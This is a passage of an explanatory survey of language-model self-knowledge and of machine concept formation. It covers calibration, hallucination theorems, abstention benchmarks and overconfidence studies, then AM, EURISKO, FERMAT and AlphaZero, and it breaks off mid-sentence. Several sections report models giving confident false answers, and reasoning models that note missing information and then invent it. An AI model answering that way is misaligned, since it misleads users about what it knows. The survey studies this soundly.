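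The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it lists them without showing how they are related. A list containing "lock", "letter" and "unknown" would not show which fact about the lock is unknown. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and they have not explained what brings a concept into the reportable part. Their exchanges also work only on concepts that are already present, so a model with no concept of how a lettered lock works would need a separate signal that something is missing, like the one for unfamiliar names.

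## How well current models judge their own knowledge

A language model can have an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent an answer. Researchers therefore also measure behaviour by checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy and whether it declines to answer questions it would get wrong.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To measure how far a model falls short of this, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of right answers. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

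calibration error = Σ (n_g / N) × |confidence_g − accuracy_g|.

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. This invented model gave 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |

The model's calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 points. Comparing only the overall averages gives a gap of 9 points, since its average confidence was 76% and it got 67% right. This gap is smaller because the model was underconfident in the last group, which offsets some of its overconfidence in the others.

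A model can be perfectly calibrated without any knowledge of the subject. For example, if it picks at random from four answers and always states 25% confidence, its calibration error over many questions is close to zero.

Good calibration on average also guarantees little about a particular question. Suppose a model states 60% confidence in every answer. Half the questions are about capital cities, and it gets them all right. The other half are about obscure birthdays, and it gets 20% right. Its overall accuracy matches its stated confidence, but 60% is much too high for the birthday questions. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, calibration can only be checked over a group of answers, and a model that is well calibrated over the whole group may be poorly calibrated on part of it.

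A second measure, discrimination, detects this fault. It is the chance that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen question it got right than about a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. Confidence assigned at random gives 50% on average, and perfect discrimination gives 100%. The model that always states 60% confidence scores 50%, because every pair is a tie.

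### Facts that appear once

Training on text tends to produce one kind of good calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. But a model whose probabilities match its training text may be unable to avoid making things up. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

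The proof builds on Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then roughly 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday never appears there. A model that imitates the text faithfully will state birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of them will be wrong because the training text doesn't include the dates. The model will rarely be wrong about capital cities, because the text mentions them many times.

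Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

- s is the share of the training examples that are the only one to answer their question.
- E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays.
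- N is the number of training examples.
- δ measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces the responses it rates as relatively likely with how often they occur in real text.

If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate on birthdays is at least 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90%, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

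The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated, so no pattern can help the model. It also assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that later questions are of the same kind as those in training. Errors in the text would probably make the model worse. But many real facts follow patterns that would help it. For example, a person's country is a good clue to her first language.

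Kalai and Vempala's original version assumed instead that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that each statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption about probabilities, this version weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes uninformative.

None of this makes false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never invents anything, but it imitates its training text badly, so δ is large. Calibration in the theorem concerns the probability of producing a text, not stated confidence. A model that declined to give an unknown birthday would violate the theorem's kind of calibration but show good judgement of its own knowledge. The theorem shows only that imitation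 leads a model to invent facts, and that later training has to stop it.

### Why tests reward guessing

Later training reduces false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that some persist partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions at the frontier of many subjects.

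*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but it also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick o4-mini.

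Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

The average score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so a model should expect to gain by answering only when its chance of being right, p, exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

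Examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the use. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. A model given the penalty can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise.

In a test of how accuracy scores discourage caution, four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers were right.

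The argument that common tests reward guessing is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much of a model's guessing comes from those rewards. The remedy also depends on the ability it is supposed to encourage, which is judging one's own confidence accurately. A model that thinks it has a 90% chance of being right when it really has 60% will keep answering at a confidence threshold of t = 0.75 and lose points.

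### Questions without an answer

A question may also have no definite answer, or leave out information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice, using more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The researchers also took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted the information before the final question.

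The study tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The main measure was how often a model declined to answer when it should have, which included asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on about 88% of a sample.

Models' success at declining unanswerable questions ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on a medical one. Size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights did about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it, and they declined less often even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. Longer reasoning made models more accurate on answerable questions but generally worse at declining unanswerable ones.

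Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentioned that information was missing, but the model then supplied the detail itself and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models represent whether a problem can be solved but often fail to act on that information.

These results fit the guessing argument, because training on problems that all have a checkable answer never rewards a model for declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models became worse at abstaining in the final stage, which was reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A carefully written instruction improved abstention, so the models had some ability to abstain that they were not using. These models are old by the standards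 of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of this kind of training than about current systems.

### Right answers and false ones

Newer scores are available for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It began with 6,000 expert-level questions in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. A second figure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions that a model did not get right:

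hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, when the benchmark launched in November 2025, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. GPT-5 gave false answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't answer correctly. That is about 49% of all the questions, more than it answered correctly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

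Artificial Analysis reports that the highest net score on the same version of the test rose from 33 in April 2026 to 44 in September. Models improved in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the leader in April, answered no more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it gave false answers to at most 23% of the questions, down from roughly 40%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, one point behind the leader in September, did well mainly because it answered more questions correctly, getting 67% right and about 24% wrong.

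Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 still has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published rates are enough to calculate how Fable and Carbon would compare if wrong answers carried no penalty or a 3-point penalty.

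| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 4.6% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable scores highest if only accuracy counts, and Carbon leads by a wide margin if false answers are heavily penalized. Fable might have declined more questions if the prompt had stated that each error would lose 3 points, so the last column describes only the answers it gave. Still, the most accurate model gave false answers to about two-thirds of the questions it did not get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. A model of late 2026 can thus combine wide knowledge with few false answers, which no model did when the test began.

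Memorisation probably does not explain the scores. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

A low hallucination rate can also come from caution alone. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and in September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is no higher than 46, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It may know less than Carbon, or it may decline questions it could have answered. Distinguishing the two would require making the model answer the questions it declined and counting how many it got right.

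### Predicting success before trying

Judging whether you can finish a job is different from judging whether you know a fact. The woman at the shed has to judge whether she can open the lock before she spends an afternoon on it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on this kind of judgement, with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

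In the first, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and then, separately, attempted them. Barkan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, although most discriminated better than chance. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident and discriminated better than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

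In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each offer. It earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and saw the results of its earlier jobs. By design, the model could do half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A model that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per offer. The experiment included 512 such sequences.

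GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its failures and made about zero profit throughout. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer offers as it went on, down to about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. It must already have had some idea which tasks to avoid, because declining at random would have earned nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after failing at about half the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, but the estimates were wrong.

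The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software. After each action, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Of ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned step by step did no better than the others.

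Some of the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct programs, which may account for part of the measured overconfidence. But faulty tests cannot explain why confidence rose during failed attempts, or why models were also overconfident on the short tasks. An agent that becomes more confident while it is failing has little reason to look for a different method, so this weakness also limits its ability to make new tools.

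### People and models on the same questions

People are overconfident in most of the areas that psychologists have studied. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on the same tasks in five studies. In the first, 502 Americans, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predicted the winners of American football games over ten weeks of the 2023 season, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. The calibration error here is the gap between a participant's estimated and actual accuracy for the week.

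| | Games predicted correctly | Estimated correct | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

People were slightly underconfident as a group, which is unusual. Some guessed too high and others too low, so their individual errors were much larger than the difference between the averages. ChatGPT's calibration error was significantly smaller than people's, but Bard's was not.

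Luck accounts for much of the error. Someone who knew that she gets 60% right over a season would still be off by about 10 percentage points in a typical week of 14 games, so ChatGPT did about as well as anyone could. But it could do this without judging each week separately. Its estimates stayed close to 67% every week, and a single sensible figure was enough, as with the model that states 60% for every question. The chatbots are also several generations old.

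Discrimination is a better test of whether a person or model can tell the questions it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, Cash and colleagues found that chatbots' discrimination was generally as good as people's or better on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports a similar pattern. Human experts and language models chose between two versions of a scientific abstract, and both were more often right when they were more confident. The study measured the models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to the two texts, not from anything they said about themselves.

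People and models may reach their estimates in different ways. A person can notice that a question looks hard, and also that an answer is slow to come to mind. Cash and colleagues presume that chatbots have only the first clue. But Gemma 2 has internal signals for unfamiliar names that follow what the network can retrieve, which suggests that this presumption is too strong, at least for recalling facts.

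We do not yet have a human figure to compare with the models' overconfidence on long practical tasks. Barkan and colleagues tested no people, since paying programmers to attempt hundreds of software repairs would cost far more than running a trivia quiz.

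## How new concepts can be formed from old ones

A woman may know that she cannot open a lettered lock but lack the idea that would help her, that a key can be a piece of information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. If he was right, people fix the limits of a machine's thinking when they choose its basic concepts.

### Fodor's puzzle

The developmental psychologist Carey (2014) sets out the premises of Fodor's argument in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*.

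1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and test the hypothesis against evidence. A child learning the word "padlock" might guess that it means "a lock with a shackle".
2. She can only form hypotheses from concepts she already has, joined by logical terms such as "and" and "not".
3. If she can put the right hypothesis together in this way, she could already express the concept. The evidence only tells her that this is the right one.
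4. If she cannot put it together, she can never test it, so she cannot learn the concept.
5. Learning therefore never increases her *expressive power*, which is the range of things she is able to think.

Fodor concluded from this that most concepts we express with a simple word, such as "dog" or "cancer", must be innate. He argued that they have no definition in simpler terms, so by step 4 nobody can learn them.

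Carey rejects the first two steps. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid that food without choosing between hypotheses. Someone who sees her first kangaroo can store what it looks like and treat it as a new kind of animal. She then has a new basic concept that she has not defined in terms of others.

This is easy because people are already prepared to think in terms of kinds of animal, so the new concept fits into a system they have. Carey's harder cases are concepts that don't fit into any existing system. Her answer, summarised in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), is that children can build systems of concepts more powerful than the ones they started from. Her main example is counting.

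### How children learn what "seven" means

According to Carey, young children have three ways of representing quantity, none of which can represent exactly seven. They have a rough sense of amount, which cannot distinguish 10 things from 11. They can keep track of up to three objects at once by holding a separate mental symbol for each, though they have no symbol for "three". They also learn words such as "a" and "some", and the difference between singular and plural.

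Carey thinks children get from there to the counting numbers by a process she calls Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

1. Shortly after her second birthday, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four" while touching objects one at a time. The words are placeholders. They have an order, but they mean no more to her than "a, b, c, d" would.
2. She learns that "one" applies to a single object. Some seven to nine months later she learns what "two" means, and later "three" and "four". She does this by storing a model of a small set and matching other sets to it, object by object.
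3. She notices that when she counts a set of three, the last word she says is also her word for a set of that size.
4. She lines up the order of the words with the series of sets, and infers that the next word in the list always stands for one more object.

The process takes about a year and a half. A child who has learned what "two" means but not "three" cannot hand over five toys when asked, although she can recite the word "five". After the last step, she can hand over the right number for every word in her list. "Seven" means exactly seven to her because of its place in the list, and she never had to define it from the concepts she had as a baby.

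Some evidence supports this account. Carey reports that people without a list of counting words, such as speakers of Pirahã in the Amazon, show no sign of representing larger numbers exactly. She also describes an experiment with Alex, an African grey parrot who could say how many objects a set of up to six contained. His trainer taught him to call the written numerals 1 to 6 by the same words, without showing him the numerals next to sets. The first time she asked him which of two numerals was bigger, he answered correctly. The shared words had evidently linked the numerals to the sizes of sets.

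### Whether the child could already express it

Fodor and the philosopher Georges Rey think the puzzle returns in the last step, where the child infers a general rule from a few cases. They hold that she cannot infer a rule she cannot yet express. Carey reports that Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, distinguishes having a concept from being able to use it now. Bootstrapping may explain how a child starts to use a concept, but on his view she must have had it all along.

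Rey also raises the philosopher Nelson Goodman's problem that any evidence fits more than one rule. What the child knows about "one" to "four" fits the rule that each word adds one object, but it fits equally well the rule that each word adds one object up to "six" and two objects after that. Rey objects that Carey's account does not explain why children choose the first rule.

Carey replies that Rey's notion of possession is empty. If a child possesses every concept she could eventually use, then even the fiercest opponent of innate ideas would agree that people possess all their concepts at birth. On Goodman's problem, she thinks psychologists have to discover which constraints guide children's guesses, but need not justify those guesses. She concedes that she does not know what powers of logical reasoning infants have. If these turned out to be enough to define the numbers, she would no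 longer claim that learning to count increases expressive power.

A 2012 computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues shows what such a definition could look like. They gave the program 15 building blocks, including the concepts of sets of one, two, three and four, the order of the counting words, and a rich logic. It found a rule for saying how many objects a set contains. If the set has one object, the rule answers "one". Otherwise, it removes an object, works out the answer for the rest, and gives the next counting word. For a cup, a ball and a shoe, the rule removes the cup and then the ball, answers "one" for the shoe, then "two" for the ball and shoe, and "three" for the whole set.

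The program considered more than 11,000 hypotheses on the way. Carey finds this unrealistic and points out that the number would grow enormously if the program also had a child's many other concepts. In *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, the psychologist Spelke (2011) doubts Carey's own account of the integers and looks for other ways language could help.

The question remains open for children, but it matters less for machines. A universal computer can express any concept that a program can define, so even if Fodor is right, the range of concepts open to it is enormous. Carey's complaint about the 11,000 hypotheses points to a more practical limit, because a machine can't use a concept that it can express but never finds.

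### Expressible but out of reach

Suppose a program builds definitions from 10 basic symbols, and the definition it needs is 12 symbols long. There are 10¹² strings of that length, so a program that tests a million a second would take up to 12 days.

Now suppose the definition consists of three parts of four symbols each. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 strings of four symbols, so the program can soon find all three parts. If it stores each part under its own new symbol, it has 13 symbols, and the full definition is three symbols long, so it has to test at most 13³ = 2,197 more strings. The whole search takes about a hundredth of a second.

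The stored parts don't let the program express anything it couldn't express before, so Fodor's conclusion still holds. But with them, the program can immediately find a concept it would otherwise almost never reach. DreamCoder learned to sort lists by using routines it had stored earlier.

If the program stored all 10,000 short strings, it would have 10,010 symbols and about 10¹² strings of three to test, as many as before. This would bring back the utility problem that slowed early planners. To form concepts, a machine therefore needs a way to judge which ones are promising.

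### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. *Combining* joins familiar ideas, as when someone puts an alarm in a padlock. *Exploring* produces something new within accepted rules, such as a key with a new pattern of teeth. *Transforming* changes the rules. To arrive at the lettered lock, locksmiths have to drop the assumption that a key is a metal object, because no amount of work on the teeth will lead them there.

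Whether a computer program is exploring a space or transforming it depends on how we describe the program. A program that can drop the assumption about keys must contain some procedure for dropping assumptions, so we could also say it is exploring a larger space that includes different assumptions. Boden's distinction is still useful if we ask which parts of a program can change as it runs and which stay as people wrote them.

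### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes a program that formed mathematical concepts without being given a problem to solve. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly about sets, lists and operations on them, and no knowledge of numbers or proof. It stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, most of them empty, for such things as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth.

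AM used about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to try to fill them. Some created new concepts, and others added tasks to a list, with reasons for doing them. For instance, if AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added the task of generalising it, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. AM always did the task with the best reasons next.

The traces that Lenat printed show how AM got from equality to prime numbers.

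1. AM looked for pairs of equal structures, such as two identical lists, and found hardly any. It therefore tried to generalise equality.
2. The definition of equality went through two lists together and compared their items. AM dropped the comparison of the items and kept the rest. The result was a weaker concept, which holds whenever two lists have the same length.
3. AM then looked for a standard form, so that two structures would have the same size exactly when their standard forms were equal. It replaced every item with the letter T, which turns a list of a cup, a ball and a shoe into (T, T, T). The person at the keyboard named these standard forms "Numbers".
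4. AM tried its list operations on numbers. One of them takes a copy of the second list for each item in the first and joins the copies together. Given (T, T) and (T, T, T), it produces six Ts. This is multiplication.
5. A heuristic recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting operation. For 12, the inverse of multiplication gives (12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 2, 3). By pooling the numbers in such collections, AM arrived at the concept of a divisor.
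6. Another heuristic recommends extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 examples with two divisors and 11 with three. All 11 were squares, and their square roots all seemed to have exactly two divisors. AM calculated that this was very unlikely to be a coincidence and raised its interest score for numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600. The user named them "Primes".

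AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of a unique collection of primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it could not prove either. It also reached some familiar concepts by unusual routes. For example, it arrived at twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, by considering cases where two primes add up to a third. All primes except 2 are odd, so one of the two being added must be 2, and the other is then 2 less than the sum.

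This exploration was impressive, but AM had more help than is apparent from a short summary. The user supplied names, as well as efficient methods for finding square roots, factors and divisors. AM got from "same size" to numbers through the operation that looks for a standard form, which was one of its 115 starting concepts. The printed task list comes from what may be Lenat's best run.

In one of his experiments, AM alternated between the best task and one chosen at random, and it made progress about half as fast. Its choice of tasks therefore mattered less than one might expect. Some of its success must have come from starting close to so many good concepts.

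### Why AM ran out of ideas

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program of the same name to illustrate a general fault in AI research. They argued that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, so other researchers could not build on it. This obscurity makes it hard to separate what the heuristics achieved from what Lenat had prepared, though it does not show that AM's results were false.

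Lenat's own explanation of AM's limits was that it could discover a new field, such as the study of primes, but not new heuristics suited to that field. Lenat and Brown recall in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that it seemed simple at the time to fix this by making heuristics one more subject for the program to investigate. *EURISKO* describes the resulting program, which stored heuristics as concepts with slots of their own so that heuristics could modify other heuristics. In Boden's terms, the rules that guided the exploration could now change too. Lenat tried the program in eight different domains.

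This was much harder than Lenat had expected, and the difficulty helped him and Brown understand why AM had worked. AM's concepts were short definitions in LISP, a programming language based on lists and functions. LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful concept, as it did with equality. But AM's heuristics were longer programs, and a small change to one usually produced nonsense. For EURISKO, Lenat therefore split each heuristic into many small pieces, so that changing one piece was more likely to leave a sensible rule.

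The computer scientist Tom Dietterich traced these successive explanations in an online discussion. He considered AM a successful demonstration but a methodological failure, because nobody ran the follow-up experiments needed to find out what caused its successes and failures. The LISP explanation is therefore plausible but not well tested.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes CYRANO, a reimplementation of EURISKO, and likewise concludes that a discovery program needs a notation whose form closely matches its meaning. If that is right, whoever chooses the notation does part of the discovering. For example, a program that describes locks by the shape of their keyholes can produce endless variations without producing a lock that has no keyhole. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, similarly concluded from AM that a well-designed search can invent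 a fairly sophisticated concept but soon stalls, and people have to set up another search for the next one.

### Inventing a missing term

Researchers in logic programming study a narrower problem. Their programs receive some facts and some examples of a relation, and have to find rules that explain the examples. Sometimes a good set of rules needs a term that appears in neither the facts nor the examples. Finding such a term is called *predicate invention*.

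For example, a program might know who is whose mother and father, and receive a list of people and their grandchildren. It can explain the list with four rules, where the arrow means "if":

- grandparent(A, B) ← mother(A, C) and mother(C, B)
- grandparent(A, B) ← mother(A, C) and father(C, B)
- grandparent(A, B) ← father(A, C) and mother(C, B)
- grandparent(A, B) ← father(A, C) and father(C, B)

The first rule says that A is B's grandparent if A is the mother of some person C, who is B's mother. If the program invents a new term, X, three shorter rules are enough:

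- grandparent(A, B) ← X(A, C) and X(C, B)
- X(A, B) ← mother(A, B)
- X(A, B) ← father(A, B)

We would call X "parent". The program can find it by trying rules that contain an undefined term, looking for definitions of that term that fit the examples, and preferring the shortest complete set of rules. Trying undefined terms makes the search much larger, so people usually restrict the forms that rules can take.

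The new term saves more rules the more it is used. Defining great-grandparents would take another eight rules without it, since each of the three links can be a mother or a father, but takes only one with it. "Parent" is therefore a concept in the sense used here. It groups mothers with fathers, and the program can use it to define siblings, cousins and ancestors.

In this example, the new term only shortens the rules, since the program could already express them without it. In other cases the program has to invent a term. Suppose it must recognise anyone who is married to a descendant of a king. With only the terms for mothers, fathers, marriages and kings, it would need one rule for the king's children, another for his grandchildren, and so on without end. If it invents "descendant", a few rules can cover any number of generations, because the term can be defined using itself: a person's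 descendants are that person's children and the descendants of those children.

Fodor could correctly reply that the program had this power from the start, because its designers allowed it to introduce terms that refer to themselves. But this power is very general, and the designers did not have to think of descendants, or even of families.

### Learning which concepts are interesting

Lenat wrote AM's standards for what is interesting by hand. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues tried to have a program discover such standards in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). Their environment, FERMAT, starts from a few mathematical concepts and builds others with nine fixed rules. One rule turns a statement about particular things into a statement that such a thing exists. For example, it turns "x times z equals y" into "there is a z such that x times z equals y",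 which means that x divides y. Four more rules produce conjectures, and an automatic prover tries to settle them.

At each step, FERMAT chooses which concepts to develop further by using a short program that scores each concept for interestingness. Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved these scoring programs much as FunSearch evolves its functions, letting each version guide FERMAT for a minute at a time. In number theory, a version's reward was the number of items FERMAT rediscovered from a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems based on a textbook.

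In another version, EvoAbstract, a language model also picked out useful routines from successful scoring programs and stored them for reuse. This table shows the average number of items rediscovered from three starting points. The last, a number system with only 27 elements, had a separate list of 67 items.

| How FERMAT chose concepts | Zero and "next number" | Basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
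|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved scoring program | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with stored routines | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

Evolved scoring programs clearly did better than the simple standards. Starting from zero, "next number" and equality, the system reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. From basic arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. But storing routines helped from only one starting point, and the results there varied so much across four runs that the difference may be due to chance. EvoAbstract, which stores routines, improved faster at first and then got stuck, apparently because the stored routines made its later attempts too similar.

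Like AM, the system explores without changing its basic rules. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe creating such rules automatically as an open problem. The reward also depends on a list of what people already find interesting, so a valuable concept missing from the textbook receives no reward. A scoring program that works well on known mathematics might also give promising new concepts high scores, but the experiment did not test this.

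Most recent systems judge how interesting a theorem is by a single standard, such as the length of its proof compared with its statement, or by asking a language model. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compares such standards with the choices mathematicians recorded in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main theorems and main definitions of each file.

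Gangloff measured how often a method ranks a listed item above an unlisted one from the same field, so guessing would score 50%. His method combines many features that anyone can compute as soon as the item is written, such as its length, its novelty and the depth of the results behind it.

| What the ranking used | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Features known at the time of writing | 78% | 61% |
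| How much later work used the item | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's judgement | 76% | 55% |

A theorem's interest is largely visible as soon as it is proved. Mathematicians tend to single out theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements, especially when the proofs build on a deep chain of results from several fields. Combining these features with the language model's judgement raised the score to 81%. But when Gangloff removed clues from the surrounding text, his method could pick out the theorem people had chosen from among close variants only 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing.

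Definitions matter more here because a new definition introduces a new concept. Their value was hard to judge in advance, and the language model did little better than guessing. Later use was a better guide to their value, but a definition's form did not predict how much people would use it. This fits the example of the invented term "parent", which is worth little until the program has several relations to define with it. It also suggests that the short strings in the earlier calculation may look much alike until one turns out to be useful.

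Gangloff proposes that a machine keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. This is sensible, but every definition the machine keeps gives it more to search through. FERMAT had this problem with primes, which it needed for much of the number theory on its list. By the time it discovered them, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could make little use of primes.

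## Whether recent AI results in mathematics and science contain new concepts

AM and FERMAT store their concepts as definitions, so a reader can see when they form a new one. A neural network holds whatever concepts it has in its weights and activations. When it succeeds at a hard task, it may have relied on a new idea, on many small regularities, or on something in its training text, and we can't tell which from the success alone. Two studies from 2025 investigated this under controlled conditions.

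### Chess concepts that people did not have

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games, so people did not supply its concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of these concepts and teach them to people.

They started from positions where AlphaZero chose one line of play over a plausible alternative. Let z be the activations for a position in the chosen line, and z′ those for the matching position in the rejected line. They looked for a pattern v such that

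v · z ≥ v · z′

at every step, where v · z measures how strongly the pattern is present. This gave them many candidates, and they applied two filters. First, a candidate had to be teachable. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that showed the pattern, and checked whether it then found better moves in other positions of the same kind. Second, the pattern had to be easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, which suggests that people rarely play that way.

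Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions chosen to illustrate the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in these positions, then tried new positions, and all four did better. With only four players, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts rather than practice. But the filters are a sensible way to look for a concept that nobody has named, because they select patterns that group positions, help to choose moves in new ones, and can be learned by another player.

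### Predicting orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues obtained the opposite result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next, and it became very accurate. Newton explained such orbits with a single law. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

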